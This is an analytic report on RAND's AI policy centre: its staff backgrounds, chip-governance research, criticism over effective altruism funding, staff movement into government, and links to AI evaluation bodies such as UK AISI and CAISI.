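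By June 2026, RAND had tightened its requirements for residents. Candidates needed "demonstrated familiarity" with how AI capabilities were developing and with the technology's "catastrophic risks", and RAND no longer accepted an ability to learn quickly instead. They also had to be able to weigh safety against innovation, competitiveness and feasibility. RAND still preferred government experience but did not require it.

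Someone who had spent a year at GovAI would meet the 2026 requirements more easily than an official who had never worked on AI. But RAND asked for knowledge of the risks, so a sceptic who had studied the arguments could also qualify.

### People from AI governance groups

Michael Aird has the closest documented ties to the AI safety community of anyone in this group. He had been a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, according to Rethink Priorities' *Michael Aird*. He was also co-director of IAPS until November 2023 and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied catastrophic risks, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*. At RAND he was a fellow, then an associate director of CAST.

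Aird has since left to run AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird* credits him with helping the RAND centre grow to more than 100 people. RAND's own figure in 2026 was more than 75, possibly because the two count part-time staff or fellows differently. Aird still advises IAPS, which trains people for this field, and sits on the board of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

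Lennart Heim came from GovAI, where he led work on the governance of computing power, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*. He then led research on the same subject at TASP, according to Just Security's *Lennart Heim*, and also taught at RAND's graduate school. He had already built up his research programme before RAND hired him, and he continued it there with better access to officials.

Christopher Byrd had done AI policy research at GovAI and at the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. ERA Fellowship's *2023 Mentors* describes him as a RAND fellow interested in export controls on AI and the security of the data centres that train leading models. He had also taught middle school and worked on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

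Ashley Lin, the fellow who was still finishing her bachelor's degree, had done research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Matheny's former think tank. At RAND she studied AI, semiconductors, energy, and relations between the United States, China and Taiwan, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Arthur Goemans was a summer fellow at GovAI, then a research fellow at RAND, and was due to return to GovAI as a research scholar, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Arthur Goemans*. He trained as a lawyer and had worked for a commercial law firm and several European Union institutions. His AI research has included safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

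### People from government, security and computing

Others came to RAND after long government careers. Matt Chessen, a career US diplomat, was deputy science and technology adviser to the Secretary of State and led the State Department's AI strategy. According to Lawfare's *Matt Chessen*, he led work as a RAND fellow on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

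James Gimbi had led teams that helped victims of cyberattacks by criminals and foreign states. RAND's *James Gimbi* lists him as a visiting technical expert on the secure development and use of AI. Before joining RAND, he advised in the US Senate on emerging technology and homeland security, through a fellowship that places technologists in Congress. Matheny and Alstott also worked in government before RAND, at the White House.

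Kyle Kilian has worked in both national security and AI safety. He spent 15 years in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, including deployments in support of special operations. He then worked at two organisations concerned with AI risk, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment and the Transformative Futures Institute, before becoming a senior technical analyst at RAND. According to RAND's page *Kyle Kilian*, his recent research covers AI security and how AI can help find software vulnerabilities.

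Two other fellows came from computing. Kevin Wei had worked in the technology industry and was a fellow from 2023 to 2025, studying how to test AI systems and how the law should treat them, according to RAND's *Kevin Wei*. Gaurav Sett had two computer science degrees and had interned as a data scientist at organizations including the Federal Reserve Board and The Washington Post. After his fellowship he began a doctorate at RAND's graduate school, according to IFP's *Gaurav Sett*.

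These cases don't show what share of the staff came from the AI safety community. CAST's staff page names only eight leaders, four of whom head research on AI policy, AI security, biological risk, and the overlap of AI with biology. Staff who publish or speak at events are also more likely to have public biographies, so the named hires may not be typical.

### What these hires brought: the example of AI chips

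RAND's gain is clearest in research on computing power, or "compute". Compute appeals to people who work on policy because it is physical. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Governments can restrict who buys the chips, and engineers can count the calculations in a training run to estimate roughly how capable the finished model might be.

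Heim brought an understanding of how fast the computing power used for AI was growing. He and his colleagues had estimated that the growth was exponential, and in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* he said that an exponential trend is the point at which to alert policymakers. The growth rate matters to anyone writing rules. If the largest training run doubled in size every year and a government set a reporting threshold at the size of today's largest, the largest run three years later would be eight times the threshold, and many smaller developers would have to report as well.

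Gabriel Kulp, a computer scientist, studied "hardware-enabled mechanisms" as a RAND fellow. These are features built into a chip to report or limit how people use it. He wrote a RAND working paper about them with Daniel Gonzales and others. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper's aim was to develop technical solutions that could exempt some products from US export controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. A manufacturer might then be able to sell a powerful chip abroad because the chip itself would prevent the uses that worried the government.

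One such mechanism is an operating licence. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, described a version of it in the same month as the RAND paper. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a security module into the chip, and the chip runs only while the module holds a valid licence key.
2. The key expires after a set time, and the manufacturer or a regulator issues a new one.
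3. If the owner turns out to have obtained the chip illegally, or the user refuses a check that the law requires, the issuer withholds the next key.
4. The chip stops working when the old key expires.

Checking where a chip is would help with the third step. A trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, which makes the estimate less precise, but a chip cannot appear closer than it is unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine.

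That exception is the main difficulty with these mechanisms, because the chip's owner can open it, probe it or try to extract the key. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop with specialists from several fields to set out the remaining problems. They thought the mechanisms could let developers report facts such as the amount of computing power used without exposing trade secrets, but concluded that robust systems that work at scale would need more research. An agency deciding whether to rely on such a mechanism needs staff who can judge how hard it would be to break, and few people trained only in policy can do that.

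Kulp's co-authors on the 2025 paper came from the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits in the AI safety community, and from universities in the United States, Europe and Singapore. According to a note in the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, the views are Kulp's own and not those of RAND or its funders.

Kulp also worked on protecting the most sensitive AI data centres from the most capable attackers, and he began building and testing prototypes, according to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*. Operating licences for chips need similar skills, because a chip with a licence has to resist its owner much as a secure data centre has to resist intruders and spies. Kulp has since left RAND and now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a nonprofit that develops security for AI systems, according to a later biography from MATS.

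He knew the AI problem, and RAND in return gave him a colleague familiar with its defence customers. Gonzales, his co-author on the working paper, is a physicist and senior RAND scientist whose expertise includes electronic warfare and communications. According to RAND's *Daniel Gonzales*, Gonzales examines technology and policy for the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, and for other agencies. As the CNAS proposal shows, though, the idea of licensing chips did not belong to RAND and would have reached Washington without it.

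### The dispute inside RAND

Some RAND employees were unhappy with this new work. In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that staff had raised concerns about RAND's ties to effective altruism, and he obtained audio of a meeting where they did so. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about the report in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter. Some employees worried that RAND, having accepted Open Philanthropy's money, had become a vehicle for putting the movement's ideas into policy. The newsletter describes "a wave of internal concern" but doesn't give the number of RAND's nearly 2,000 employees who shared it.

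Bordelon thought it normal for people to move from the White House to a think tank, but their links to a movement he associated with the leading AI companies troubled him more. He said Open Philanthropy's money was hard to refuse because it often came with few conditions beyond the subject to study. As a result, he argued, policy researchers who thought existential risk was crowding out other problems were reluctant to say so publicly, and think tanks repeated one another. He also said even critics thought most of the people raising fears about existential risk were sincere.

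According to Schreckinger, RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of RAND's policy recommendations. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting President Biden's AI executive order. This statement concerned only Matheny and did not address the employees' broader complaint.

Outside critics soon made the same complaint. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated the accusations from inside RAND and described Matheny as one of several effective altruists in its leadership. In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to Matheny asking for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or whose pay came from another organisation. He pointed to the Horizon fellows at RAND and to Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist there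 who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. Much of his letter accused the Biden administration of censorship.

The biographies partly support the employees' complaint. None of the hires described here lists privacy, bias or copyright as a main subject, the problems that critics thought existential risk was pushing aside. But most of them worked on chips, cybersecurity, China or the testing of AI systems, which are ordinary subjects for a national security centre and matter to people who don't fear human extinction. Critics also suspected that technology money was drawing attention away from rules that would burden AI companies. During the fellowship, however, Wei co-wrote a 2024 paper on regulatory capture in the AI industry, in which companies bend regulation to their own interests.

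## Which RAND staff and fellows moved into federal agencies and Congress?

RAND says that people from its AI centre have gone on to the National Security Council, the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and Congress. However, searches of public biographies, fellowship lists and news reports found no named person who left RAND for an agency, the White House or Congress between 2023 and 2026. They did find several people who moved from government to RAND, and two who held a government role while working at RAND.

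RAND's claim may well be true. A junior official rarely has a public biography, and national security offices publish few staff names.

### Three routes into government

Most people enter government through an ordinary appointment, in which an agency or congressional office hires them, pays them and directs their work. Career officials generally keep their jobs when the president changes, while political appointees normally leave. In Congress, each member and committee hires its own staff, so a job can disappear after an election.

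TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists with members and committees of Congress through fellowships, which let an office try someone out before hiring them. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people, including a former Army officer on the House China committee's staff and a cryptography specialist in Senator Ron Wyden's office. None of their biographies mentions RAND.

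Five of these fellows stayed on in permanent jobs in 2025, which brought the number of alumni working as congressional staff to 35, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the five now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on subjects including AI, export controls and permits for data centres. TechCongress lists each person's name, office and subjects, so anyone can check its claim.

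The Horizon fellowship works in a similar way but also covers federal agencies. Binghamton University lists its past hosts as including the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls chip exports. Both received offers to continue working in government. Neither counts as a RAND move, though RAND lists BIS and Congress among the places its own alumni have gone.

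The third route is an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually called an IPA assignment. A federal agency borrows someone from another employer, and that person normally goes back afterwards. The Act covers state and local governments, universities, tribal governments and some other organisations, including federally funded research and development centers and nonprofits that offer research or advice to governments.

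RAND staff could therefore qualify, but RAND CAST is not itself a federally funded centre, so its staff would probably have to rely on the nonprofit category. The agency would then have to certify that RAND fits that category. Regulations from the federal Office of Personnel Management also require at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer. A permanent RAND researcher would meet this requirement, but a fellow on a six-month stipend probably would not.

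An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The work must benefit both sides. They negotiate whether the agency pays all, part or none of the salary.

Staff on loan to an agency must follow most of the ethics laws that bind other federal employees, including limits on political activity and on dealings with the government after they leave. The main conflict-of-interest statute bars them from official work on matters that would affect their own finances or their home employer's, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. It does not automatically cover the finances of the employer's donors, who are the focus of much of the criticism of these assignments.

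### Ben Buchanan's assignment from Georgetown

Ben Buchanan did not come from RAND, but he is an example of how an IPA assignment works. He taught at Georgetown University and was a senior fellow at Matheny's former think tank there, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and by December 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI, according to a transcript published by The Cipher Brief (2024).

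Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and during that time he brought Buchanan in under the IPA. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement from papers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act:

1. Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll and continued to pay his salary and benefits.
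2. Buchanan worked on AI policy for the White House.
3. At the end of each month, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown.

Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, even though the payments came through the university. In a Horizon fellowship, by contrast, a nonprofit pays the fellow from donations.

If one assignment covered Buchanan's whole time in government, it would have come close to the four-year limit by the end of 2024. He may instead have moved to an ordinary appointment when he changed jobs.

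Critics objected to the interests behind Buchanan's former employer, the think tank CSET. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that fellows hired in this way might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

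Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

According to the papers, the government paid Buchanan's salary, which supports him on the narrow question of pay. Readers can't tell from them whether CSET's funding affected his views. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The timing also complicates the accusation, because any money Open Philanthropy gave CSET in 2019 and 2020 came before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

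Buchanan's link to RAND is its president, Matheny, who hired him and then left for RAND while Buchanan stayed in the White House. Buchanan is not a RAND alumnus.

Emily Weinstein moved from the same Georgetown centre to the Commerce Department. CSET's *Emily Weinstein* lists her as senior adviser in the office of the under secretary who oversees export controls, with "IPA" after the title. These two cases show that AI policy researchers used the IPA route. No comparable documents have been found for anyone from RAND.

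### RAND's own claim about its alumni

RAND made its most detailed claim about TASP alumni in its July 2025 advert for AI policy residents. It said the alumni had gone on to "important roles" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department, BIS, Congress, government AI testing bodies, leading AI companies and other think tanks.

In a second advert from the same summer, for technical researchers, RAND gave a slightly different list, naming the Commerce Department instead of BIS, which is part of that department. RAND used almost the same wording in a later advert, but this adds little, since all three statements come from one employer trying to attract applicants.

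None of the adverts gives the number of people who moved. Four people or fewer could account for the four federal destinations, since one person may have worked first in Congress and then at the Defense Department. The number could also be much larger.

The word "alumni" is vague too. It could cover fellows, residents and permanent researchers, and perhaps Horizon fellows whom RAND hosted. It could also include a diplomat who spent a year at RAND and returned to government, whose career would be weak evidence of whether RAND helps newcomers get into government.

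Still, RAND would take a risk by inventing these moves, because the adverts also sought people who had worked in or with government, and some of them would probably know the alumni personally. It is reasonable to believe that at least a few people went to the places RAND named, but not to treat the adverts as evidence that many did.

### The moves that biographies confirm

Jeff Alstott has the clearest federal role of anyone at RAND's AI centre, but he did not leave RAND to take it. According to SCAI, he was working for the National Science Foundation in April 2025 while he ran TASP. His biography does not give the role's start date or legal basis. The foundation borrows many researchers under the IPA, but agencies can also hire outside experts for temporary or occasional work, and his title of "expert" fits the second arrangement better.

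Christian Chung is also both a RAND fellow and an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve, according to CNAS's *Christian Chung*. Before the fellowship, he spent more than a decade in the intelligence agencies, started a doctorate, and then researched the governance of computing power at the think tank IAPS, so the fellowship cannot explain his government career.

Moves from government to RAND are easier to document. Matheny went from the White House to RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a House hearing document. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, joined RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division as deputy director in March 2025, two months after President Biden left office, and now leads the division, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

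Several of the others worked on biological risks. Steph Guerra, a biologist, worked at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the White House science office, where her subjects included biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra* lists her as a senior research resident at RAND, and RAND says she now leads CAST's work on AI and biology. Earlier, she was a fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, where she looked for ways to end the threat of state biological weapons programmes.

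Byron Cohen, an epidemiologist, advised the White House pandemic office on overseeing research across agencies. He then went to DARPA's biology office, where his subjects included how much AI could help someone cause biological harm. He is now a research resident at RAND, according to RAND's *Byron Cohen*. RAND presumably hired him partly for what he had learned in government, since his work there was so close to his work at RAND.

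The table lists the best-documented cases in both categories.

| Person | RAND role | Government role | Dates | Route or direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Alstott | Founding director of TASP | Expert, National Science Foundation | Both roles in April 2025 | Held together; legal basis not stated | SCAI |
| Christian Chung | Fellow | Intelligence officer, Navy Reserve | Not stated | Held together; reserve service | CNAS |
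| Jason Matheny | President | White House technology and security posts | Joined RAND in July 2022 | Government to RAND | *Jason Matheny Biography* |
| Matan Chorev | Deputy director, then director, of the division containing CAST | State Department policy planning | Joined RAND in March 2025 | Government to RAND | RAND |
| Steph Guerra | Senior research resident, then head of AI and biology | Veterans Affairs; White House science office | Not stated | Government to RAND | Aspen Security Forum |
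| Byron Cohen | Research resident | White House pandemic office, then DARPA | Not stated | Government to RAND | RAND |
| Matt Chessen | Fellow | Deputy science adviser to the Secretary of State | Not stated | Government to RAND | Lawfare |

James Gimbi was a TechCongress fellow in the Senate before he joined RAND, according to RAND. The table leaves him out because he also worked as a consultant, and his biography doesn't make clear which job came just before RAND. Kyle Kilian, the former intelligence analyst, worked at two AI risk organisations after leaving government and before joining RAND.

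None of these biographies describes someone who worked at RAND, took a government post and then returned. Guerra and Cohen, for example, appear to have first joined RAND after their federal jobs.

### After January 2025

The change of administration in January 2025 led many officials to move to think tanks. Pirate Wires traced 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy, along with ten people from a Defense Department office. Most of the top AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. Chorev joined RAND two months after the inauguration, which fits this pattern.

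Anyone who had left RAND for a political post under Biden would normally have lost it when the new administration took office. Career officials could have stayed, and the new administration could have hired others from RAND. RAND published its adverts at least six months after the inauguration, but the phrase "have gone on to" does not mean that the alumni still held those posts.

### What a list of fellows would settle

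The share of fellows who entered government cannot be calculated because neither the number who finished the fellowship nor the number of those who took a federal job is public. RAND's staff page for CAST lists the centre's leaders but not its fellows or alumni. A useful list would give each person's dates at RAND, next employer and route into the job.

Public biographies are a poor guide to how many fellows entered government. Kevin Wei stayed on as an adjunct technical analyst after his fellowship, according to RAND. Gaurav Sett, Michael Aird, Gabriel Kulp and Arthur Goemans all had research or nonprofit work lined up. None of the five is known to have taken a federal post. But researchers need public profiles and many officials avoid them, so the biographies could show this pattern even if a large share of fellows had entered government.

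Even a complete list of those who entered government would not show whether they would have done so without RAND. People who choose policy research already want to influence decisions. Matheny described "a selection effect" among RAND's recruits in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that many had left academic research because they wanted to affect a consequential policy.

A fairer test would compare fellows with similar applicants whom RAND narrowly turned down. Suppose RAND had trained 80 fellows and 16, or 20%, took federal jobs within two years. If 12% of the narrowly rejected applicants did the same, the difference would be 8 percentage points, or about six fellows, and the other ten would probably have entered government without RAND. The comparison would still be imperfect, because RAND presumably picks the stronger candidates, whom agencies would also prefer.

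## How closely is RAND tied to government AI evaluation bodies?

RAND's best-documented tie to a government AI evaluation body is with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). RAND Europe, its European arm, won a £348,959 contract from the institute, and one former RAND fellow has worked there. RAND's known ties to the American body are weaker. That body's leaders came from other organisations, and a planned research grant that drew complaints from Congress in 2023 may never have reached RAND.

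### What the evaluation bodies do

An AI evaluation body tests advanced AI models, mainly to find out whether they could help someone do serious harm. Its staff might measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and check whether the developer's safeguards work. UK AISI also studies criminal misuse and the risks from AI systems that act on their own.

The Commerce Department set up the American body, originally called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former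 Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). He still wanted CAISI to evaluate commercial AI systems, so the testing continued.

CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

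Other governments have similar bodies. An international network of ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Former RAND staff at the evaluation bodies

RAND says that TASP alumni have taken important roles at UK AISI and at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the EU's AI law to the most capable models. The claim appears in two RAND job adverts, one for evaluation scientists and the other titled *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*. Neither advert names US AISI. Both list the Commerce Department, but it also runs export controls, so RAND alumni there may never have tested a model.

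Kevin Wei is the only named person whose career supports the claim. Wei was a researcher at both UK AISI and RAND, according to an Oxford University biography, which does not give the order. Britain set up the institute in 2023, the year Wei's RAND fellowship began, so Wei probably worked there during or after the fellowship. Searches of staff pages and biographies found no other RAND staff, past or present, at UK AISI, and none at the EU AI Office or the American body. As with federal agencies, junior staff often have no public biography.

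In April 2024 the Commerce Department named five of US AISI's first senior leaders in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The announcement includes a biography of each, and none lists a job at RAND.

| Person | Post at US AISI | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founded the Alignment Research Center; ran a research team at OpenAI |
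| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California; earlier DARPA and IARPA |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department's economic development agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House science office; earlier NIST |

Christiano's job was to design and run tests of leading models for capabilities that matter to national security. Of the five, he had the closest professional ties to AI safety research. He founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests, and he launched a model-testing project that is now part of the nonprofit METR. His appointment shows that a prominent AI safety researcher could reach the top of US AISI without first working at RAND.

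RAND has a few indirect connections to these bodies. METR is RAND's partner on Canary, and Russell had worked at IARPA, which Matheny once directed. Neither connection involves someone moving from RAND.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. According to Mitchell, the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes him as a serving director whom the administration pushed out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realised where he used to work.

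Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the dispute.

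The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that, like RAND, operates federally funded research centres. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, and had worked for the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after about three months (Mitchell 2026; Bennet 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman had been in his post for a few weeks at most, and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST 2026). In October Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS 2026).

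Burns's removal is weak evidence that CAISI is closed to people from the AI safety community. The reported objection was to one employer, Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, and the Commerce Department itself had chosen him. A director also attracts far more political attention than the researchers who run the tests, and little is public about how CAISI hires them. A former RAND fellow who had never worked for Anthropic would not face the same objection, but might face a different one because some Republicans have criticized RAND since 2023.

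CAISI's duties were changing as well. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberspace. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If more testing becomes classified, evaluators with security clearances will have an advantage. That could help former RAND fellows, because the American fellowship is open only to people who can obtain a clearance.

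### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST director Laurie Locascio about the agency's plans to fund AI safety research outside government. The signers included the chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (Nextgov, 2023) also covered the letter. The letter did not name the groups NIST planned to fund, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (Politico) identified RAND as one of them.

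The dispute had begun six weeks earlier, on 2 November, when NIST staff told committee staff that the agency intended to make grants to two outside groups. President Biden had signed the AI executive order three days before. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told Politico there was no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then held a public listening session about US AISI on 17 November and briefed congressional staff on 11 December. It did not mention the grants at either event, and the lawmakers became more concerned.

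The lawmakers also objected to the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", give no evidence for their claims and disagree about basic definitions. In a footnote, they cited a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. They wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money.

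The complaint about competition is stronger than the one about peer review. An open call would have let other groups apply and let the public see why NIST preferred the winners. Peer review matters too, especially to an agency whose main job is reliable measurement, but it can take many months, and a test of an AI model may be out of date by then. NIST could have arranged an outside review that was faster than a journal's.

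Politico identified RAND from the accounts of two unnamed people, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny the identification, NIST would not discuss the briefing, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. The footnote makes the account more believable because it shows the lawmakers had RAND's work in mind. But the policy professional worked in an industry that US AISI was set up to examine, and may have had an interest in who did the testing.

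The same person said that researchers concerned with existential risk did not meet the standards of measurement science and had no benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models fairly. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said on the record that the letter suggested Congress was starting to see "how much measurement matters" in deciding how to regulate AI.

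A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account of the November briefing, unless NIST had changed its plans or staff had presented an early idea as a settled one. It is unclear whether RAND ever received a grant, and the other intended recipient has not been publicly identified.

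The lawmakers were not trying to shut US AISI down. Ten weeks later, three of the six, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for an extra $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). By 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, was calling for Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST.

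### RAND Europe's contracts in Britain

The British government's payments to RAND are much better documented. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of UK AISI, awarded RAND Europe the £348,959 contract to work for the institute from January to July 2026, according to DSIT (2026). At about $1.33 to the pound, that is roughly $460,000, or 0.1% of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025.

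The contract is not for testing AI models. It concerns the use of AI in critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. According to DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), RAND Europe was to work in roughly this order:

1. Map which sectors use AI and for what tasks, and list the most important risks.
2. Draft ways of monitoring those risks in the energy and water sectors.
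3. Extend the method to other sectors, with indicators and ways to collect the data.
4. Deliver a tested toolkit that regulators and government departments can use themselves.

One hypothetical indicator is the number of water companies that depend on the same AI supplier, since a single fault could affect all of them. This work is very different from checking whether a chatbot can help with a biological attack.

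The institute has much more control over this work than Open Philanthropy had over RAND's fellowships under its published terms. Officials set the question, expect progress meetings at least every two weeks and approve the results. The government owns everything RAND Europe produces and decides whether to publish it. The contract shows that the institute trusts RAND Europe with sensitive research, but it gives RAND no influence over how the institute tests models. RAND Europe is a different part of RAND from CAST, and the published papers do not name the researchers.

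DSIT also paid RAND Europe £49,800 for an "AGI/ASI Assessment Study" in March and April 2025, according to DSIT (2025). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human abilities. The subject is closer to the AI safety community's concerns, but the notice does not mention UK AISI, so the study may have been for another part of the department.

### Canary

RAND tests models itself through Canary, the joint project with METR that the Audacious Project funds. RAND concentrates on misuse of AI, particularly in biology, while METR studies how well AI systems can act on their own. Both aim to find dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model. Matheny called the project RAND's first to assess leading AI systems "while still in development", according to RAND's *Canary*. CAST now runs RAND's side of the work.

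According to RAND's advert for evaluation scientists, its AI Capability Evaluations team first writes a threat model, which sets out how someone could use AI to cause a disaster. The team then looks for the steps at which most attackers would fail and tests whether a model can help with them. A model that does badly on a plain written test may do better with software tools or extra training, so a test without these could make a dangerous model look safe. RAND therefore looks for people who know how to draw out a model's full abilities.

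These skills would transfer easily to a government evaluation body. RAND prefers applicants who know Inspect, an open-source testing framework that UK AISI developed. Anyone can download Inspect, so this preference is not evidence of a partnership, but a RAND researcher who moved to the institute would already know some of its tools.

The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) says that research by METR and RAND has "enabled risk-assessment work by government entities", and that the two have evaluated models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't name the government bodies or separate RAND's contribution from METR's. Some of the government work may be METR's alone, since METR has said it would use its share of the project's funding partly to help governments test autonomous AI systems. As a funder, the Audacious Project also has good reason to present the project favourably.

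CAISI signs formal research agreements with nonprofits, including one with OpenMined, which develops software for secure computing across organisations, according to NIST's *Announcement*. Searches found no similar agreement between CAISI and RAND, or between UK AISI and Canary. RAND could still share results with either body informally, since one of Canary's stated aims is to share its findings with the wider AI community.

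## Did RAND's people carry policy proposals into government?

No public evidence shows that a RAND fellow or former employee took a policy proposal into a government job and got it adopted there. RAND did help with President Biden's AI executive order of 30 October 2023, but the people who reportedly worked on the drafting did so while working at RAND.

A researcher's government job title and start date are not enough to show that they influenced a policy. Suppose a researcher who writes about chip exports at a think tank joins the Commerce Department in March, and the department publishes a chip rule in June. Officials may have finished most of the rule before March, and several other groups may have asked for it.

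### Four conditions

An agenda item is a specific proposal that AI governance researchers put forward before government adopted it. It is fair to say that a person carried one into government if four things are true:

1. The proposal came first. Researchers had made it before officials wrote the policy.
2. The person held a relevant post at the time, in an office that wrote or negotiated the text.
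3. A document or a witness links the person to the text. This could be a draft, an email or a colleague's account.
4. Other advocates would not have produced the same result.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun a decision without the person. If a rule contains an unusual number or definition that only one group had proposed, that group probably had some effect. The person probably mattered less if many groups had asked for the same thing, or if later officials with no tie to the person chose something similar.

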